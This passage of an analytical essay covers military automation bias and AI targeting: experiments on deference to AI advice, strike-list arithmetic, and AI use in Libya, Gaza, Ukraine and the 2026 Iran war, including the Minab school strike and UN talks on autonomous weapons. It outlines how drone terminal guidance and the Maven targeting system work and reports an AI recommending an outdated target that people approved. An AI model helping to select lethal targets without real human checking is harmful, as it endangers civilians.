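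The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this happened when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Making operators more suspicious of machines could therefore also lead to deaths.

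Reliable systems seem to make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because someone who has checked 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Workload also matters. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, cite experiments in which automation reduced people's mental workload, and others in which having too many systems to monitor increased it. Researchers generally expect people to rely on machines more under time pressure, because checking takes time. *Split-Second Decisions* tested this on military cadets and officers, who played drone operators deciding whether to bomb a position. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants with AI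 support were more likely to make the wrong choice it recommended, but time pressure did not increase this effect. This result is mildly reassuring, but people may need more time to notice a subtle error than an obvious one.

### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

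After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. This made eight kinds of advice, and in a ninth condition participants received none.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it, and that experts know when to doubt it.

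However, changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The survey also predates the widespread use of chatbots, so many more people now have at least some experience of AI.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. In those rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a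 well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. That is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right while the civilians got 52%. The adjustment accounted for this, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians did, and they all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

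The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The AI's advice was right in only about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with good advice. The count seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

### Simulated decisions to kill

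Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, participants then saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

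| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first judgement in deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identifications in 65% of disagreements even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box. They were somewhat less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy, which meant killing the person, than from enemy to civilian.

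Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot didn't deserve the trust it got, but participants had no good way of knowing that, because they were unsure of their own memories and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. If a person was right 70% of the time and a robot 90%, they would have disagreed in about four of the 12 trials. The random robot disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference.

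*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) reported a very different result in 2024, from a study of 81 Australian trainee officers. The trainees played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a person emerged holding a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. In some clips, AI labelled what was on screen, correctly or incorrectly. The labels had no significant effect on the trainees' accuracy, even after the researchers blurred the footage for the last 27 trainees. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake.

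The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. Even if it didn't, the two results are compatible, because the Australians could look at the object, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. People seem to defer most when they can't check the advice. That is worrying for AI targeting systems that identify someone as a militant from phone records and personal contacts, because an operator watching a video of a man entering his house can't see whether the software is right. The Australian trainees lost trust, but an operator who never learns which strikes were mistakes has no reason to.

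People may defer to human advisers as readily as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen et al., 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to choose how to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

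No group was asked to reconsider without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. Still, the robot was as persuasive as the human, although one cadet wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The special danger of a machine adviser may be that the same fault can recur in every copy.

### An operator who approves 95% of proposals

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 proposals and 10% of them are wrong. An operator accepts 95% of the proposals and rejects the other 50. The number of wrong strikes depends on how many of the 50 rejected proposals were wrong.

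| How the operator chooses the 50 rejections | Wrong proposals rejected | Valid targets rejected | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 45 | 95 |
| Catches half of the errors | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If 10% of proposed strikes are wrong and an army's operators approve 95% of proposals, then out of every 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and the operators reject only 50. They therefore approve at least 50 wrong strikes, however conscientious they are. Even if every rejection catches an error, 5.3% of approved strikes are wrong. If the operators reject proposals at random, the share stays at about 10%.

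A real operator would also reject some valid targets. An operator who catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the 900 valid targets turns down 95 proposals in total, so the approval rate falls to 90.5%. An army therefore can't judge its operators by their approval rate alone. It could test them by slipping in proposals it knows to be wrong, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

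The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many targets the system proposes, just as it mattered that the munitions monitored the road all day, even though they made fewer mistakes per vehicle than pilots. If the system proposes 1,000 targets with a 10% error rate, and the operator catches half of the errors, 50 wrong strikes remain. If analysts working without the system would have found only 100 targets, with the same error rate and no further check, they would have caused ten.

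### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

An officer can be fully responsible for a strike without feeling responsible for it. Not feeling responsible could lower the threshold for using force, because people may act on weaker reasons when they think a decision isn't really theirs.

Salatino and colleagues tested this with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets saw enemy and allied positions on a simulated radar screen and decided whether to attack. Five allies would die if they left an enemy alone, but an attack might kill allies nearby. For example, an attack that put 20 allies at a 30% risk of death had an expected loss of six, so holding fire was slightly better.

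The cadets made these decisions with three levels of help and then rated their responsibility from −100 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible"). Their average rating was 84 when they worked out the risk themselves, 72 when the system displayed it, and 59 when the system recommended whether to attack. They still felt mostly responsible, and they did not attack significantly more often with the system's help. This is evidence that advice weakens the feeling of responsibility, but not that the weaker feeling leads to more attacks.

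In later experiments, military participants reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when an AI advised them. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), this was true of cadets whether the AI was aggressive or cautious, and its advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants seemed to regain some of their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong.

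Researchers also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, indirectly. People tend to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so researchers ask them to estimate that interval. By this measure, automation had no significant effect on the Belgian cadets, although it had reduced the sense of agency in an earlier flight simulation. Morally difficult decisions were associated with a weaker sense of agency in the Belgian pilot study but a stronger one in the 2025 experiment. The cadets' own ratings are easier to interpret, though some may have said what they thought an officer ought to say.

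Experiments with money suggest that sharing a decision with a machine can change behaviour. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone else gave significantly less. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, reports that people acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, based on 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. The people in these studies gained from behaving badly. An officer approving a strike usually doesn't, though a commander under pressure to produce results might.

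It is less clear whether observers blame people less when a machine was involved. Tossell and colleagues cite experiments in which observers blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. In other experiments, observers were willing to assign moral responsibility to machines, which could leave less blame for the operator. But people may also blame the operator too much, as with the pilots who were still blamed for accidents as aircraft became more automated. None of these experiments measured how much observers blame an officer who approved a machine's mistaken strike. That could matter in court because, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

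### From the screen to combat

Civilian volunteers can be poor substitutes for soldiers. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment in which participants imagined commanding a camp and decided whether to admit civilians fleeing shelling. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused entry. The West Point results also suggest that trained officers may follow bad advice less readily than volunteers do. But most cadets have never fought, and researchers have tested few serving officers.

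Screen tasks leave out much of what could make an operator careless or afraid to refuse. They last minutes, whereas a real operator may work for hours, tired and frightened for soldiers who are asking for help. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than an army would tolerate. Errors in real use would be rarer, so operators might be less alert to them.

Rank could matter as much as fatigue. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to help someone. Rejecting the machine's proposal may feel like disobedience if a commander expects quick approvals, but none of the experiments on AI advice put participants in that position.

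An army's own rules can also cause the same mistakes. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. Operators who followed such a procedure would approve wrong strikes even if they had no automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical would help little unless the army also changed the procedure.

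## AI targeting and autonomous weapons in recent wars

Armies rarely publish how they chose a target. Most of what outsiders know about AI in recent wars comes from leaks, captured weapons, manufacturers' brochures and official denials, so the evidence is much messier than experimental data. Activists say in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some instances in conflict zones but are not in wide use. Activists have little reason to understate the use of these weapons, so this is probably right. Software that proposes targets to people is far more common.

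AI targeting and autonomous weapons could each lower the threshold for a single strike, increase the number of strikes, or both. An army lowers its threshold if it used to require two independent sources before bombing a house and now accepts a score from a program. If it still requires two sources but finds ten times as many houses that meet that standard, it will bomb more houses under the same threshold.

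### A Turkish drone in Libya

In March 2020 the forces of Libya's internationally recognised government broke out of Tripoli with Turkish support and pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later a United Nations panel of experts wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down those troops and their convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

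The panel's words, which Rešlová reproduces at length in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, don't establish that the weapons killed anyone by themselves. Some news outlets nonetheless reported the episode as perhaps the first time that autonomous weapons had hunted people. The panel's "or" leaves open which weapon attacked which convoy, and a drone that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one at the time. The panel mentions "significant casualties", but in context these seem to be losses among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it even harder to attribute any death to a particular drone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people.

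The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Its Turkish maker, STM, advertised learning software that responds to vehicles and people, but its chief executive told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Rešlová quotes two researchers who interpret the panel's account differently. Zachary Kallenborn thinks the panel heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thinks the Kargu-2 could work that way but that outsiders don't necessarily know whether it did. A witness might not have been able to tell either, because the drone looks the same in both modes.

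Libya provides no evidence that autonomy lowered the threshold for a strike. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender, and armies pursued them long before drones existed. The panel did conclude that Turkish technology as a whole had changed the course of the war, which had been a low-technology conflict with both sides trying to avoid casualties. Remotely piloted aircraft, jamming and better surveillance probably made attacks easier and more frequent, but nobody can tell what the Kargu-2's software added.

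### Target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers described three Israeli systems to +972 Magazine, a news outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Lavender reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and the Gospel proposed buildings to bomb. According to the officers, the third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they entered their family homes.

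The Gospel is the least disputed of the three because the Israeli military publicised it. In November 2023 the military's website described it as a way to produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day, half of which were attacked. The rate rose 730-fold, though the software was probably not responsible for all of the increase, since any military searches harder for targets during a war.

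The numbers for Lavender come from six officers who spoke anonymously to +972 in 2024. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that about 90% were correctly identified, and adopted the list. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take about 18 years. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking whether each target was male would have caught very few of them.

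The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Part of the disagreement may be about words, because a database that combines clues about a person can easily serve as a list of suspects. But the two sides also disagree about how carefully anyone checked the names, which the military's unreleased records could settle. The Brennan Center, a law institute in New York, cites media investigations that found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets.

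People set the limits on civilian deaths. The officers told +972 that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said it had followed the law.

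An invented example shows how lowering these limits on bystander deaths could save more lives than fixing the software. Suppose an air force attacks 100 people from a list with a 10% error rate, each at home, and kills five bystanders each time. Ten of the strikes are against the wrong person, and they kill 60 people in all. Perfect software would save those 60. If the air force kept the faulty list but refused any strike expected to kill more than one bystander, it would save about 400 people, even if it still carried out every strike by waiting until each target was almost alone.

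The software still mattered because it made a permissive order possible to carry out. According to +972's sources, before the war the army reserved the bombing of private homes for senior commanders, whom analysts investigated at length. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, regardless of rank. Analysts could not have investigated tens of thousands of people that thoroughly, so the officers turned to Lavender. If their account is right, commanders first loosened the rule on whom the army could bomb at home, and AI then increased the number of strikes it could carry out under that rule. The 20-second check loosened the standard further by letting people onto the list on weaker evidence.

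Nobody has published a breakdown of Gaza's dead by how the military found each target, so the share of civilian deaths that would have happened without these programs is unknown. Israel also bombed many sites that its analysts had known about for years.

### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using a video headset. Radio contact tends to fail as the drone descends towards its target, because hills and trees obstruct the signal and enemy jammers are often nearby.

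Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video, typically from a few hundred metres away, and marks it with a box on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores the image inside the box. In each new video frame, it finds the patch that matches best, measures how far that patch is from where it should be, and steers to correct the difference. It repeats this many times a second until the drone hits, without needing a radio link to the pilot.

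A drone used like this is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because the pilot selected the target and the software only followed it. It resembles older fire-and-forget anti-tank missiles. But the difference is small. If smoke hides the vehicle and the software locks on to another one nearby, the machine has in effect chosen a new target. If engineers add software that recognises tanks and the crew sends the drone to search a wood for them, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon.

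Such guidance seems to make drones much more accurate. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that it raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need almost seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it, so the same stock of drones would produce about five times as many hits. Her estimates probably come from fairly favourable conditions.

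Neither army publishes how many of its drones have the software. By Bondar's figures, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 were AI-enhanced, or about one in 200. The share has almost certainly grown. In 2025 Auterion, an American and German company, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, though that is still a small number compared with millions of drones a year. Both armies also use drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which avoids jamming and keeps the pilot in control. The need to resist jamming therefore doesn't always lead to autonomy, although a cable limits range and can snag.

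There is less evidence of weapons that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous strikes on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Both reports are plausible, but Saker was selling a product and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy's weapon. A captured computer also shows what a drone could do, not whether it did so in combat, and the evidence on the Kargu-2 had the same limitation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites the war's broad use of "increasingly autonomous systems" to show that autonomous weapons already exist, but many of those systems are autonomous only in flight or in the last seconds of an attack.

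Autonomous weapons haven't spread further partly because they miss too many targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. This explains the slow rollout better than moral restraint does, but the limitation may not last, since recognition software keeps improving.

AI probably did not lower the bar for a strike here, because the two armies are fighting a full-scale war in which almost any enemy soldier or vehicle is already worth a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Human-piloted drones were already cheap enough to make individual infantrymen worth attacking from the air. Terminal guidance mainly raises the number of attacks that succeed.

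Human pilots have also used drones for atrocities. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone crews had committed crimes against humanity by killing civilians in and around Kherson. The crews could see on their screens whom they were attacking, so neither better recognition software nor a rule requiring human approval of every attack would have stopped them. Stopping them required different orders or a commander who would punish them.

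### The pace of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon under Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and written intelligence onto one map. In 2024, CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets, and people are supposed to check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike, and watch the result.

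Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, supplied Maven's text functions. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarises relevant documents. Other reports describe a larger role for the software. The Washington Post, as cited by The Decoder, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon had used Maven to identify its top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

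According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. Nothing published contradicts his claim about human decisions, and no known strike on Iran came from a weapon that Maven launched by itself.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. By the third week the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM figures cited by Vision of Humanity. That is an average of about 317 a day over 41 days, which is consistent with the CSIS figures.

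CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The software probably accounts for much of that increase, but surely not all of it. A first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how much of the target list planners had already prepared. The United States had been compiling its list for Iran for decades. After the first weeks, the supply of munitions and worthwhile targets may have limited the pace more than planning speed did. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

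In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Whether a gain like that leads to more or less checking of targets depends on how a military uses it. If an army has to prepare 1,000 targets in a day and each person works eight hours, 20 people can give each target less than ten minutes of attention, while 2,000 people can give each one 16 hours. A military that kept the larger staff and let the software do the routine work could check its targets far more thoroughly than before. One that cut the staff, or multiplied the targets, could end up checking them less.

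### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact for the American missiles and was not hit by accident in an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to the compound. A more precise missile would still have hit the school, because the mistake was in the choice of target.

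The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd the same day. The missiles that hit Lamerd scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians. CENTCOM denies responsibility for Lamerd, and nothing published links AI to that strike. By late October the Pentagon had still not released its investigation of Minab. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

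Journalists have reported much of what the Pentagon hasn't published, and their accounts changed over the year. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources then said AI was not to blame, because the compound was a fixed target that people had put on a list long before the war, and the military mostly uses AI to find moving or unknown targets. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

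In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development software to recheck old intelligence. The sources' explanation, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), was "expediency".

Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the internal inquiry. Some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody updated the main database. Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. If the sources describe this correctly, it was automation bias. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars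 and now took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

The accounts from March and September are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. People let a record go out of date, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people who were in a hurry approved it. Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, but that weakness did not cause the mistake in Minab. The main database was wrong about what the building had become, so a human analyst using it would have had the same wrong information.

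The public evidence does not show that AI caused the deaths. Investigators would have to establish that officers would not have attacked the school without Maven, and the old record could have led them to the same building. The software may well have contributed, because its recommendation made an outdated entry look newly reviewed. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does little to settle whether AI caused the deaths if that person simply trusted Maven.

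Policy choices account for much of the rest. The Trump administration cut the Pentagon's programmes for reducing civilian harm in 2025, according to Amnesty. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty that falls on the attacker, not its software. None of these choices required AI, and any of them could have lowered the bar for a strike in a war fought without it.

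The pace of the strikes made the out-of-date records more dangerous, because more strikes based on them mean more mistakes. A slower campaign would also have given people more time to act on the warnings. In Iran, AI seems to have raised the number of strikes, at least in the opening days, while officials' decisions did more to lower the threshold for each one. The reported over-trust in Maven is the main evidence that AI lowered the threshold too, and it comes from anonymous accounts of an inquiry that the public can't read.

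### Whether better targeting has spared civilians

Armies also made terrible mistakes without this software. Besides the hospital in Kunduz, Lawfare cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the attackers misidentified them. AI does not have to be very good to improve on some human decisions. A system that checked a suspicious car against more sources, or noticed children entering a courtyard, might have saved those ten people.

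After Minab, CENTCOM tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder, in its account of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. Verification is a sensible use of AI because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a mistake by a program that proposes targets can kill people. But the check only works if commanders act on it, and CNN's sources say officials ignored warnings before Minab.

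Plans for military AI are easier to find than evidence of its results. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but bases this on what the system lets users do and gives no figures on civilian deaths. Albergotti makes an optimistic comparison with self-driving cars, which have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Car companies can count crashes per mile, but no army has published civilian deaths per strike with and without AI. Even if AI lowered that rate, total civilian deaths could still rise if it also led to more strikes.

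The strongest case that machines can protect civilians comes from defensive weapons. Ukraine uses interceptor drones, some of which steer themselves to the target in the final approach, to destroy the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and reserves its missiles for those heading towards people. Either system can still kill someone by accident, for example through falling debris or by hitting a friendly aircraft. But their targets are uncrewed weapons already in flight, and more interceptions usually mean fewer civilian deaths, so a lower threshold for firing is mostly an advantage.

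## What the proposed red lines would forbid

A ban on every autonomous weapon would outlaw the guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and hardly any government wants that. Most proposals therefore follow a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and restricts how armies may use the rest. Governments, the Red Cross and campaigners disagree mainly about what to prohibit, and the version that governments have come closest to accepting would forbid almost nothing that is legal today.

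### What the Geneva experts agreed

In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons that covers any weapons and technological components "operating together" to find, choose and attack a target. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts that a weapon needs to work. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording is wider. An army might use one drone to spot a vehicle, a distant computer to identify it and the nearest missile to attack it, with different machines each time. Under the new wording, all of them could count as parts of an autonomous weapon, so states might have to review the legality of sensors and software that aren't weapons. The group's chair thinks the old and new wordings mean the same thing.

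The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS sets out both tiers in detail. It would prohibit armies from using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use lawfully. It would also prohibit them from using any autonomous weapon against civilians, or where they can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires.

These prohibitions cover acts that are already illegal with any weapon, so they would not take any lawful weapon out of service. An army may not aim a rifle at civilians, for example, or fire a rocket with no idea where it will land. The prohibitions would still have some use, because a government that had accepted them would find it hard to argue that it need not understand what its software will attack.

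The restrictions would change more. Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, and the area, duration and number of those attacks. They should make sure the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human involvement. They should also be able to switch it off in time, or build it to destroy or disable itself. Under the second option, a drone that flies without a radio link could comply by disarming itself after ten minutes.

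States argued longest over the human role. In March, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference is substantial because an operator who honestly tries to check a target in three seconds has shown good faith, and perhaps even care, but has no real control. Many delegations objected, and the September report compromised on "control and human judgment", which at least keeps the word "control".

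States cut other parts of the draft. In August the ICRC urged them to keep its requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version mentions none of these, and that states also removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats pushed for the cuts. They also removed a requirement that people review the military targets an AI system has identified before a strike.

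The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" may matter less than it seems. According to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects, which is impossible with an unpredictable weapon. Dropping design and development is more serious, because a commander deciding whether to send munitions over a busy road depends on tests the developer ran years earlier, and the text now places few requirements on the developer's work.

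The report is also not a treaty. Türkiye said in another United Nations transcript that the word "must" in the text reflects only duties that each state already has. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left the instrument's legal status unsettled, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

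### What the Red Cross and the campaigners would add

The ICRC accepts the July version of this text as a starting point and would add a true red line. States could not develop or use autonomous weapons that react to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern a weapon looks for in its sensor data. The rule would ban a drone that searches for human shapes but not a missile that searches for tanks.

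The ICRC would also allow autonomous attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it is protected again once they get off. A munition launched ten minutes earlier cannot detect that change. Earlier drafts contained a similar limit, but states removed it.

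These two rules would leave very little that an autonomous weapon could lawfully attack in a campaign against an armed group, an effect the ICRC doesn't mention. Armed groups seldom have warships or radars, and their members travel in ordinary cars and pick-up trucks and sleep in ordinary houses. The American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were almost entirely against armed groups, and they are the best evidence that weapons that are safe for their users lead to strikes on lesser targets. The ICRC's rules would keep autonomous weapons out of most such campaigns, though governments could still use remotely piloted drones.

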